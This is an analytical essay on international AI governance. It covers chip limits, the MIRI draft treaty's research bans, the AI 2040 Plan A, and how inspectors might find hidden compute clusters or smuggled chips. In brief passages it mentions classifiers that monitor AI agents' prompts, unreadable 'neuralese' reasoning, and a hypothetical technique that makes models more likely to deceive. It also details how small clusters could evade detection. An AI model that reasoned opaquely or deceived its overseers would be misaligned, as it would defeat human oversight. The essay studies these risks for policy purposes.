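Models look weaker when they have to choose what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether they could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers had preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models picked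 similar broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. The second test is slightly unfair because a good idea that nobody published would count against the model, but both studies indicate that people still have an advantage in choosing projects.

### When chips supply the labour

Whitfill and Wu's model also covers AI systems that can fully replace human researchers. Labour becomes

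L = H + (A × K_inf) / c,

where H is human labour, K_inf is the compute available for running AI systems, and c is the compute it takes to run one AI researcher when such systems first appear. Better algorithms raise A, so the same chips can run more researchers.

If AI systems did all the work, chips would supply both the experiments and the labour. Taking away 99% of the chips would remove 99% of each, and research effort would fall by 99% whatever the value of σ. In the earlier example with σ at 2.58, 35% of the effort survived because the human researchers were still there. Full automation would therefore make research more sensitive to a chip limit, and the argument over substitutes and complements would matter less.

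That percentage is a little misleading, because research would be starting from a much higher level. Eth and Davidson expect that, soon after full automation, it would be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. If there were a hundred times as many, a project with a hundredth of the chips would still have as much labour as the whole field has now, though far fewer chips for experiments. In a partial counterargument published by Epoch AI in July 2026, Phil Trammell says he thinks progress may depend on how well millions of automated researchers can divide up their work and recombine the results, so they could achieve less than their number suggests.

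Research isn't fully automated yet, and the tasks that still need people may slow the rest for some time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research as many complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. In the model, better AI gets more research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that need a person. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could be another bottleneck, according to the paper. OpenAI's data are fairly consistent with the model, since high-level planning was still a tiny part of what its agents produced in August. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

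Automation also makes it riskier to limit training runs without limiting what else companies do with their chips. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. Over the following week, the chips allocated to those models for reinforcement learning fell by 59%, but the company moved other models onto about 85% of the freed capacity. If a halt only banned large training runs, companies could use the idle chips for small experiments and research agents, which might speed up algorithmic research. To prevent this, governments would have to shut down the chips or control what companies ran on them, and controlling their use would itself restrict research.

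Automation would also reduce a covert project's need to recruit people. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have relevant skills, and few of them can advance the frontier. As long as people do the research, a covert project has to recruit some of them, and other governments can notice who has disappeared from view. An AI researcher is a file that anyone with access can copy. Monitoring AI agents may raise fewer objections than monitoring people, but the agents are harder to find, especially if they can run on consumer hardware.

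The project would still have to divide its chips between running agents and running their experiments. TasteVal doesn't capture this trade-off because its 40-hour limit excludes the compute the models used to think. On sixteen H100s the trade-off could be severe, particularly if the agents were large models. It would ease if the costs of running agents kept falling. If they fell about threefold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues found after adjusting for hardware prices, an agent that needed all sixteen chips at first would need about five a year later, leaving eleven for experiments.

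## What proposed agreements would do about research

Nobody knows how much a limit on chips would slow AI research, so some proposed agreements also regulate research directly. Two detailed proposals take nearly opposite approaches. The MIRI draft would ban the most dangerous research and stop people from sharing it. *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026, would make almost all research public and let governments decide which discoveries companies may use.

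### The research articles in the MIRI draft

Article VIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research that would bring superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task) materially closer, or that would make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds of work:

- methods of training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capability towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute needed to develop it
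- methods of training superintelligence on scattered computers outside monitored facilities, or of evading the training thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The restrictions on chip research protect the limits on hardware. For instance, a data centre with more efficient chips would use less electricity for the same work, so it would be easier to hide.

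A new body, the Research Controls division, would classify restricted research as either controlled or banned. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They would have to prevent banned research and stop people from funding, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The ban would cover many kinds of help so that nobody could escape it by splitting a project between countries. If a company in one country hired someone in another to operate chips in a third, all three governments would be responsible.

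Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, is exempt as long as it doesn't advance general capabilities.

The draft does not specify which restricted research would be banned and which merely controlled. The division, with a representative from each member state, would decide. It could also change the definition of restricted research, including at a researcher's request. For example, if brain-inspired AI began to look like a route to superintelligence, the division could restrict that too. Some flexibility is hard to avoid in a fast-moving field, but it means governments would be agreeing to a ban before they knew what it would cover.

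Article IX would require each government to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working close to the boundary, explains the rules and punishes violations. Scher and colleagues think the penalties may need to be severe. In a footnote, they raise the idea of treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The agency would also run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. Governments could check on one another by interviewing researchers, monitoring their employment and placing auditors in high-risk organisations.

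### How the wording has changed

An earlier treaty text accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Article VIII of that text restricts more research than the later draft does, and Article IX allows closer monitoring of researchers.

| | Text accompanying the book | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement to frontier methods that raises capability or makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use | Improvements that significantly raise capability or dramatically cut the compute for development |
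| Approaches other than machine learning | All restricted | Restricted if they would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Narrow applications | No exemption | Exempt unless they advance general capabilities |
| Monitoring of researchers | Employment and whereabouts | Employment |
| Interviewers and auditors | The treaty's own agency | The United States and China |

The newer wording would leave many more researchers unrestricted, but the words "significantly" and "dramatically" could permit a lot of algorithmic progress. Ten changes that each cut training compute by a tenth would not look dramatic individually, but together they would cut it almost threefold if their effects multiplied. Gundlach and colleagues found in their experiments that most individual improvements to the transformer were fairly small.

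Scher and colleagues seem to want a broader ban than their article describes. In their commentary, they say the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train. The division would restrict far more everyday research if it followed the commentary than if it followed the article, which might allow steady progress from small gains to continue.

### Plan A and open research

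*AI 2040* is a scenario that recommends a way for the United States and China to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It was published by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, described where unchecked AI development might lead. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*.

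In the story, the two governments stop large-scale AI research for about six months in 2029 while bringing nearly all AI chips into monitored data centres. They then let progress resume below a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, they pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI reaches about the level of the most capable people. They spend the following years on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

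Plan A would let training compute grow while governments held back algorithmic progress. It predicts that algorithms would spread even from secure data centres, because researchers who went home would probably tell their governments about them. A supplement, the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, compares four options and gives rough guesses at how much algorithmic progress would leak.

| Option | What people outside could learn | Share leaked |
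|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all algorithms, code and experiments | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Approved reports, plus whatever researchers remember when they leave | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Very little, because researchers and auditors must stay on site | 14% |
| Shutdown of compute-intensive research | No new large-scale research to leak | Not applicable |

The figure for total transparency is below 100%, presumably because much of the training data would stay secret. The planners acknowledge that they aren't security experts, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but the comparison is still useful. Filtering would give up much of the benefit of openness and, by their estimate, still let almost half of the progress escape. Governments would have to confine the researchers to keep much more of it from escaping.

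The planners prefer total transparency, mainly because they worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects. If only companies and a few officials could see the research, governments would depend on the companies for advice on regulating them. Openness would also let many more people study the safety of the latest models.

Model weights would remain secret, partly because a covert project could quickly put them to use. The plan would cap the data leaving the research centres at about one megabyte a second. At that rate, stealing a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take less than twelve days, so for models of that size, at least, the plan would need to rely on its public log of outgoing data to catch the theft. According to Astral Codex Ten, stealing a model over such a connection would take decades, but that is true only of far larger models.

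Transparency would make permitted research much easier to check. In Planned Obsolescence, a staff member at METR says outside evaluators currently have to justify each piece of information they want to publish, and companies can redact the results. Under Plan A, anyone could look at the training process and see whether a company was following the rules. Rival companies would be especially good at spotting violations. But transparency would not reveal research in a hidden laboratory, and that laboratory could also use the published algorithms.

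It is less clear that openness would slow research. The supplement argues that companies would have less reason to look for new algorithms if they had to share them immediately. They might, for example, lose interest in "neuralese", a way for models to reason in internal signals that people can't read. However, researchers also like to publish, as the transformer's inventors did. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes Romeo Dean, one of the plan's authors, as accepting on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. Publication would still help regulators identify what to restrict.

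### Davidson's objection

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that Plan A would make a failed agreement much more dangerous. Computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while governments held back software progress. If the deal collapsed, a country could turn all those chips to AI research immediately and adopt every published algorithm that regulators had forbidden companies to use.

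Davidson uses an estimate from the plan's modelling that ten times as much compute makes AI-driven research about five times as fast. At that rate, 100 times as much compute would make it 25 times as fast, and 10,000 times as much would make it about 600 times as fast. Progress that would have taken a year before the deal would take two weeks in 2033 or less than a day in 2040.

These numbers are very uncertain. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* estimates that cutting compute tenfold would slow such progress sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship held for increases, the speed-up would be between 12-fold and 64-fold in 2033, and between 150-fold and 4,100-fold in 2040. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that research also takes time that chips can't shorten. If an experiment takes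 a week, running more experiments alongside it won't produce its result any sooner. The larger figures therefore look implausible, but even a 12-fold speed-up would compress a year of progress into a month.

Plan A tries to prevent this with what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other side. If either country cheated, the other could destroy the cheater's data centres.

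Davidson doubts that the threat would work. Governments might take days to detect a violation, which could be too late. They might also decide against retaliating, because the other side would probably respond in kind and both economies would by then depend on their data centres. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can detect a nuclear missile launch, whereas governments might have to rely on a divided panel of experts to tell them that dangerous AI research had begun.

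Davidson leans towards the reverse arrangement, at least at first, in which countries would stop adding chips and let algorithms improve slowly. A country that broke the agreement would have less unused computing power to exploit. Governments could also add chips later if necessary, but would find it hard to destroy valuable data centres they had already built. The main drawbacks are that better algorithms would leak to covert projects, and that companies might adopt techniques such as neuralese sooner. Davidson is unsure which arrangement is safer overall.

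The choice partly depends on what governments can verify. The AI Futures Project accepts that a version of its plan that limits compute would be easier to enforce. It also leaves open how much limits on large experiments would slow software progress, and says another approach may be necessary if the effect is too small. This is a significant concession, because slowing software while allowing more compute is central to Plan A.

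The MIRI draft would reduce Davidson's problem by capping training, limiting research and allowing for limits on chip production. It wouldn't eliminate the problem, because a country that left the agreement would still have its existing chips. But if people had obeyed the research ban, that country would have no published forbidden algorithms to use.

### The politics of slowing down

Neither plan has enough political support to go ahead. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the American and Chinese governments weren't worried enough to agree to a halt, and proposed starting with smaller measures, such as transparency and confidence-building. Plan A would require companies to give away some of their most valuable secrets. Planned Obsolescence also notes that the United States would lose a large part of its lead over China, and expects any real agreement to involve more limited access for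 independent auditors.

China might not want the deal either. Plan A predicts that China would accept because it would otherwise fall behind, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that Chinese leaders will see themselves as losing. It estimates that the American lead in models is perhaps eight months and points to China's lead in many other industries. In reply, Kokotajlo accepts that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but thinks the United States would then have more reason to.

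In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter about pacing AI development, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, questioned what "pacing" means. The word could mean a ban on larger training runs, a limit on new algorithms, or a capability ceiling that rises every year. These policies need different kinds of inspection, and Plan A would allow training runs that the MIRI draft would forbid.

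### Three projects near the boundary

Deciding which projects count as "dangerous AI research" is much harder than agreeing that governments should restrict it. The table applies the proposed agreements to three hypothetical cases.

| Project | Text accompanying the book | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better optimiser for medical models | Restricted if it improves frontier methods | Exempt unless it advances general AI | Public, with governments deciding on its use |
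| An interpretability finding that halves training compute | Restricted | Probably restricted | Public, with governments deciding on its use |
| A method that halves the cost of running models | Probably restricted | Unclear | Public, with governments deciding on its use |

An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training. If a hospital developed a better one for models that read scans, the work would seem to qualify for the MIRI draft's exemption because its purpose is medical. But optimisers often work on many kinds of network, so this one might also reduce the compute needed to train language models. The hospital wouldn't know unless somebody tested it on a language model, and that test could itself be restricted research. The Research Controls division could run the test, but it would then be doing the kind of work it was supposed to restrict.

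One compromise would let the hospital use the optimiser and share its finished models while keeping the method confidential. This would protect the agreement, but other medical researchers could not use the method. As a partial backstop, the draft would also have inspectors check that monitored training runs used only approved methods, though this would miss runs too small to need monitoring.

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. Safety researchers doing this work might find that many parts of a language model learn the same thing, and realise that removing the duplicates would halve the compute needed for training. Their project would probably have been legal when it began, but the discovery might be restricted. Under Article IX, they could report it through the secure system so that the authorities could contain it.

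Reporting discoveries would work only if the researchers recognised what they had found and trusted the authorities enough to come forward. Severe penalties might make some of them keep quiet. Reports would go to the Research Controls division, which has a representative from each member state. A government with a covert project could therefore learn about the most useful discoveries through the system meant to contain them, unless the division restricted access even among its own members.

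A ban broad enough to prevent such discoveries could also prolong the halt if it restricted too much interpretability research. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for ending the halt could be a strong record of solving alignment problems, and interpretability may be part of that work. Plan A would instead let experts debate in public whether a line of safety research was worth the extra capability it might bring. That would probably lead to better-informed decisions, but a covert project could use a discovery while the debate went on.

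The MIRI article restricts methods of training general-purpose AI, so it seems to allow the method that only makes finished models cheaper to run. But its commentary includes advances in inference, the process of running a model, among the kinds of progress that a ban would need to cover.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* considers two ways in which using more inference could undermine training thresholds: a model may give better answers if it computes for longer, and it may produce better data for training its successor. MIRI found that the thresholds did not completely break down in the first case. Cheaper inference is also a concern because reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt many problems, so generating those attempts more cheaply could directly reduce the cost of training.

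But cheaper inference would also help everyone who uses AI, and the MIRI draft is meant to keep existing models available. I expect the division would treat most work on inference as controlled research and ban it only when it clearly made training cheaper or models much more capable. That would preserve many of the benefits, but officials would have many projects to review.

### Who decides, and how quickly

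In a borderline case from the Plan A scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let a model acquire skills after its release. Chinese regulators think this is safe, but American regulators disagree because safety tests done before release would no longer be enough. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and after threatening each other, they eventually agree on a ban.

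*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this isn't a decision procedure. Governments would be reluctant to let a rival threaten much of their economy without knowing how they would settle disputes. Kokotajlo replies that the authors discussed adding more rules and decided against it, and that transparency combined with deterrence would still be better than the present situation. The MIRI draft is more specific about who draws the boundary, but its Executive Council gives the United States and China a veto each, so they might still have to settle a serious disagreement by bargaining.

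Many cases would never reach a president. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an Indian company that publishes a paper about making its model more pleasant to use. Academics suspect the model has also become smarter, but the paper is too vague for them to reproduce the method. An overworked American regulator raises the matter with India while other companies copy the technique. Months later, tests suggest it may make models more likely to deceive people, but by then everyone is using it.

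The commenter guesses that regulation of this kind would at most halve the pace of progress, and would favour companies willing to bend the rules. This is speculative, and AI assistants might help regulators keep up. Even a twofold slowdown could be worthwhile. If the compute needed for a capability would otherwise fall threefold a year, halving the pace on a logarithmic scale would reduce this to about 1.7-fold. A tenfold safety margin would then last a little over four years instead of about two. More broadly, the commenter suggests that governments might do better to control chips instead.

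### Objections and replies

The MIRI draft would restrict what scientists can study, teach and publish. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but defend them as necessary to keep algorithmic progress from undermining the limits on compute. Their case is weaker if algorithms would improve only slowly under those limits.

The restrictions might also be illegal in some countries. The draft is modeled partly on the American law on nuclear secrets, which can apply even to information that private citizens develop. Scher and colleagues note that it is unresolved whether this part of the law is constitutional. A ban on publishing algorithms could raise the same question.

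Secrecy could also make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Kokotajlo gives this as a reason for caution in the AI Futures Project discussion, where one participant wants to make spreading advanced AI knowledge a serious crime. Kokotajlo is open to stricter rules if governments can find a way to limit this harm. Another participant points out a problem with sharing research only between the American and Chinese governments. If someone discovered a very efficient algorithm, both governments would have it, and each could use it without the other knowing.

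Critics also fear that governments would abuse their new powers. The MIRI draft would let governments monitor researchers' employment and punish those who work on forbidden topics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but think an uncontrolled race is worse, because it could leave control of superintelligence with as few as one to ten people. They suggest narrow powers, international oversight and transparency as safeguards. The comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close and somebody could control it, but less persuasive to anyone who expects slower progress. Neither of the draft's articles on research gives scientists a right of appeal to an independent court.

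Plan A would interfere less with researchers but could give governments access to much private information. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* says that only a small share of the world's AI computing would run with a firm guarantee that nobody kept users' data. Since most of the economy runs on AI in the scenario, this could expose almost everything people do. Kokotajlo replies that surveillance would probably be worse under most of the alternatives, and that the plan would still work if much more AI use were private. A commenter answers that governments would have every reason to adopt the monitoring and drop the privacy protections.

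Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would sacrifice useful AI capabilities, but they regard even a 10% risk of human extinction as unacceptable. They would let people keep using existing models and developing narrow ones. Astral Codex Ten gives more weight to the harm from delay, since attempts to hold back technology have often left people poorer and in worse health. It also argues that a longer wait for better AI leaves more time for a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that AI might have helped to prevent.

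This is partly why Plan A allows rapid progress below its capability ceiling. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. The scenario includes cures for many diseases and extremely fast economic growth in the 2030s, so on its account people would give up relatively little by waiting for superintelligence. But those benefits come from the same expansion in computing power that worries Davidson, and governments would find it harder to limit that expansion once their economies depended on it.

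## Physical traces of AI research

A government that signed one of these agreements would want to know whether the other signatories had stopped the research they promised to stop. The obvious things to look for are AI chips and the buildings that house them. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) consider compute a better target for governance than data or algorithms, partly because it is easier to detect. Scher calls chips and data centres the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint, but adds that the research needs relatively few chips. How much an outsider could see therefore depends on how far along a project is.

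### From an idea to a training run

The table follows a researcher's hypothetical idea from first thought to full use. The idea is a new way for a language model to choose which earlier words to compare, and it will eventually halve the compute needed for training. The hardware amounts are illustrative and assume H100s running at half their top speed.

| Stage | Computing | Material trace | Who could see it |
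|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | None | Perhaps some notes | Colleagues |
| Code | A laptop | A few changed files | Colleagues, or a company that hosts the code |
| Small experiment | 8 H100s for a day (3 × 10^20 FLOP) | A chip purchase or rental, a little extra power | Chip dealer or cloud company |
| Validation at scale | 1,000 H100s for a week (3 × 10^23 FLOP) | A large purchase or rental, industrial power and cooling | Also the electricity supplier |
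| Large training run | 10,000 H100s for just over three weeks (10^25 FLOP) | A dedicated site, or much of one | Also satellites and foreign intelligence agencies |

An idea for a new algorithm leaves no physical trace. The code that implements it is nearly as hard to detect, since it might be only a few hundred lines in a file that looks like any other. If an AI agent does the thinking and programming, that work runs on chips that use some electricity. But from outside the building, an agent inventing an algorithm looks the same as an agent fixing a website.

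The small experiment is the first stage that needs specialised hardware. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so eight would have cost about $250,000. Those eight draw about as much power as an electric car charging at home. A dealer would have a record of the sale, or a cloud company of the rental, but neither record would show that the customer was testing a new algorithm.

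To test whether the gain holds in bigger models, the researcher might then need 1,000 H100s, which would cost about $31 million to buy. An electricity supplier would notice a new customer of that size, though it might not know what the customer was doing. The large training run takes ten times as many chips, and its power connection, cooling equipment and deliveries are much harder to explain away.

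### Finding clusters by size

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. Nobody can measure what share of hidden clusters would be detected, so the last column of this table is a rough judgement based on how much power each cluster would use and how many ordinary buildings use as much.

| H100s | Power | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | Prospects of finding it |
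|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 6 hours | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 2.3 days | Inspectors could probably find it |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 23 days | Uncertain |
| 100 | 140 kW | 8 months | Difficult |
| 16 | 22 kW | 4 years | Very difficult |

A site with 100,000 H100s uses as much electricity as a small city. It needs a high-voltage connection and a lot of cooling equipment. Satellites can photograph both during construction, and infrared images can show the waste heat. A 14-megawatt site is less distinctive because it could be a factory or an ordinary data centre. Still, an intelligence agency could plausibly check the candidates one by one against a list of declared sites.

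Even in the United States, records of data centres that draw around one megawatt are poor. In November 2026 the US Energy Information Administration proposed an annual survey of data centres of 1 megawatt or more, to replace estimates of their power use with figures from each facility, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). One megawatt is enough for about 700 H100s, so the survey would leave out many smaller clusters that could do useful research. It would have about 1,400 filers, which gives some idea of how many innocent sites inspectors would have to rule out in one country.

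A cluster of fewer than 100 H100s fits in a few cabinets. At a hospital or university, its power use and heat are hard to distinguish from those of other equipment, and satellite images can't show which room holds the chips.

More efficient chips make clusters harder to detect from their power use. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a cabinet containing 72 recent chips, has the capacity of about 180 H100s but draws about as much power as 100. A cluster of newer chips might therefore go unnoticed in power records that would have revealed an equally capable cluster of H100s.

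The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is far below the size at which power records or imagery would be much help. Researchers made about half of the discoveries in Barnett's catalogue with no more than eight H100s, and the draft would not require anyone to declare a cluster that small. The chips would be legal, so inspectors who found such a cluster would still have to work out what the owner had been doing with it.

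Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters, although he leaves a full analysis to others. Inspectors who found only some clusters might still deter people with a lot to lose, but they couldn't give another government much confidence that the research had stopped.

Scher and colleagues propose combining power monitoring with supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, inspections and informants. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI compute. Agencies would then rely less on what other countries chose to declare, but they would face the same difficulty with small clusters.

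### Following chips from the factory

Sales records are useful because every chip comes from a factory, whatever the size of the cluster it ends up in. Only a few companies design leading AI chips, and only a few factories can make them, so governments could track new chips from the start. Finding chips already sold is harder. American export controls restrict which chips companies can sell to China, and attempts to measure smuggling around them show how much existing records miss.

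The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' figures implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but the researchers considered these data patchy and probably unreliable. The median estimate of 140,000 chips would be enough to build 8,750 clusters at the MIRI draft's 16-chip limit.

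Epoch AI makes two estimates of the size of the chip smuggling trade, one from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other from evidence of their resale in China. Because every successfully smuggled chip must go through both steps, each estimate is a check on the other. However, both start from indictments and investigative journalism, so Epoch AI has to infer the total from the cases that came to light.

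Shipping records can reveal individual routes. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy only about 430 H100s at the 2025 price. This figure isn't directly comparable with the CNAS estimate, which uses different evidence and covers a single year, but the gap suggests that investigators can trace only a small part of the trade through shipping records.

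Larger quantities can go missing too. C4ADS also examined Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that the company's Malaysian data centres have tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. In November 2026, a GB300 NVL72 cabinet reportedly turned up at a Shanghai site linked to Megaspeed. According to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026), the server manufacturer Gigabyte said the cabinet was a licensed sample that had gone to Malaysia in late 2025, but nobody had confirmed how it reached China. The cabinet has about eleven times the capacity that the MIRI draft would allow outside a monitored facility.

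Chips that report their own location could help inspectors. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia plans location checks for some cloud companies outside the United States but has given no start date. The article cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which leaves an area of more than 1,200 square miles to search. A check could show that a chip had left Malaysia, but not which building it was in.

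An agreement might produce better records than export controls do, because both the United States and China would have promised to open theirs. This would help a lot against smugglers and private companies, but less against a government that wanted to keep some of its own chips out of the records.

### What monitoring shows at declared sites

Once inspectors know about a cluster, they can monitor how its owner uses it. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors start by checking whether the chips are training new models or running existing ones (inference). Inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring that could be built into the hardware.

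Training and inference make different demands on hardware. During training, the chips repeat a regular cycle of adjusting the weights and exchanging the results. During inference, the weights stay fixed and the work depends more on what users ask for. Scher suggests that automated tools could classify workloads using signs such as power draw and memory traffic, along with information about the user. Cloud companies already offer similar tools for detecting unauthorised cryptocurrency mining.

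Experimental classifiers can distinguish training, inference and other work with about 98% accuracy on recent Nvidia chips. At that rate they would misclassify about 20,000 jobs in every million, so inspectors would need a way to follow up on suspicious cases. Reinforcement learning also blurs the distinction between training and inference, because it includes a lot of inference.

Telling a banned experiment from a permitted one is much harder. Suppose the imagined researcher tests the new method at a declared site while a colleague trains a medical model with a well-known method. Both jobs are training runs and might use the same chips at about the same power. The difference that matters is in a few lines of code, and even someone who read them would need to know which methods the agreement restricted.

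Governments could avoid this problem by banning all new training on declared chips. Inspectors would then only have to distinguish training from inference. But the ban would also prevent the development of new medical and scientific models, many of which the MIRI draft is meant to allow.

Some engineers want to collect much more detailed evidence. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, describes a system that could identify each pass of data through a model and link it to the hardware that processed it. Separate computers would repeat some of the calculations to check the results. Inspectors could then confirm that a site was running only approved models for permitted uses. According to the paper, broad totals, such as a model's training compute or the share of chips used for training, would probably not be enough evidence.

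Scher is cautious about lists of approved models. A site's owner would have to prove which model its chips were running, but AI companies keep much of their software secret. Inspectors would also need to be sure the approved models couldn't do restricted research, which current tests can't establish. The closest precedent is the technology meant to stop people from copying films and software, which Scher notes has a poor record.

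If AI agents do the research, inspectors could use classifiers to read their prompts and outputs. AI companies already do this to catch other forbidden uses, and Scher thinks they could fairly easily check for AI research too. He expects it to be much harder to prove to outsiders that the classifiers cover every chip. Agents need relatively few chips, so even a small unmonitored cluster could leave a serious gap.

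Most of the technology for verifying AI workloads is not ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, suggests that an agreement to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Satellites and inspectors could help confirm that a data centre was off. Better monitoring would let data centres reopen, so the main benefit of monitoring might be to make an agreement less costly.

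A proposal to slow AI companies down raises a similar measurement problem. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would have companies log every computing job, with details such as the user, the model and the chip-hours. The logs would show what share of compute went to research on AI capabilities. In one example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%.

Dean and Larsen think that auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. That would be accurate enough to confirm a cut of this size. But if the 6% is a share of a company's total compute, a company with 100,000 H100s could have 6,000 whose use was uncertain, which is 750 times the eight chips that were enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue. An audit could therefore show that a company had greatly reduced its research without showing that it had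 stopped.

The disclosures also depend on auditors knowing about all the relevant compute. Lifland (2026) warns in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that the use of chips that auditors don't effectively monitor could undermine nearly any restriction on AI research.

### Checking large training runs for unknown methods

Scher highlights one check that could work even if inspectors missed the original experiment. Anyone wanting to train a model on a monitored cluster would submit their code, and inspectors would search it for methods that were new and relevant to frontier AI. The rule could cover all monitored training or only runs above some size. Software could do much of the review, which would help developers keep their code confidential.

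The check works because small clusters are of limited use for training large models. Someone might discover the imagined innovation on a few hidden H100s, but would want thousands of chips to make the most of it. Under an agreement, inspectors would probably monitor nearly all clusters of that size. If the researcher submitted the new method, reviewers could notice that nobody had declared it.

This check would detect the use of banned research, and it might reduce the incentive to do the research, especially for methods whose benefits grow with scale. But it can't rule out banned research entirely. Scher acknowledges that it would miss an algorithm both developed and used in secret data centres.

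Reviewers would also need a reliable record of what was already known when the agreement began. AI companies keep many of their methods secret, so an unfamiliar technique might be an old trade secret rather than the result of banned research. Companies could declare these methods in advance, but the catalogue would be very valuable to anyone running a covert project.

A review of code could also miss improvements in data, which can save more compute than a new model recipe, because a developer could use familiar code with a much better dataset. Scher therefore suggests reviewing training data as well. Researchers have proposed ways to verify which data a developer used for a model, but these aren't ready to deploy, and governments would still have to decide which improvements in data to forbid.

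The MIRI draft's version of this check would not cover runs below 10^22 FLOP, so a researcher could train many small models without review, even if the experiments broke the research rules. The check is still worth having because it covers the permitted runs where a new method would be most useful.

### Untracked chips and secret data centres

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying a research ban. Their owners could use them both to test algorithms and to run AI agents that think of new ones, which would reduce the need to recruit experts.

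*AI 2040*'s supplement on covert projects estimates how many chips a government could hide. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The giant data centres would be easy to find, and customer records would lead inspectors to most of the rest.

The supplement, as quoted by a commenter in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's research agenda, estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal and diverts the compute competently, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. The 1.5% in the summary is just above the top of this range, so it is close to a bad case.

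The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so these percentages amount to between 200,000 and 2.8 million of them, with a median that the commenter gives as 1.5 million. That many H100s would draw about two gigawatts, and even the chips in the Shanghai cabinet would need more than one gigawatt to provide the same capacity. A reply points out that the estimate doesn't yet account for the chance of detection. Hiding that much compute for years may be considerably harder than diverting it.

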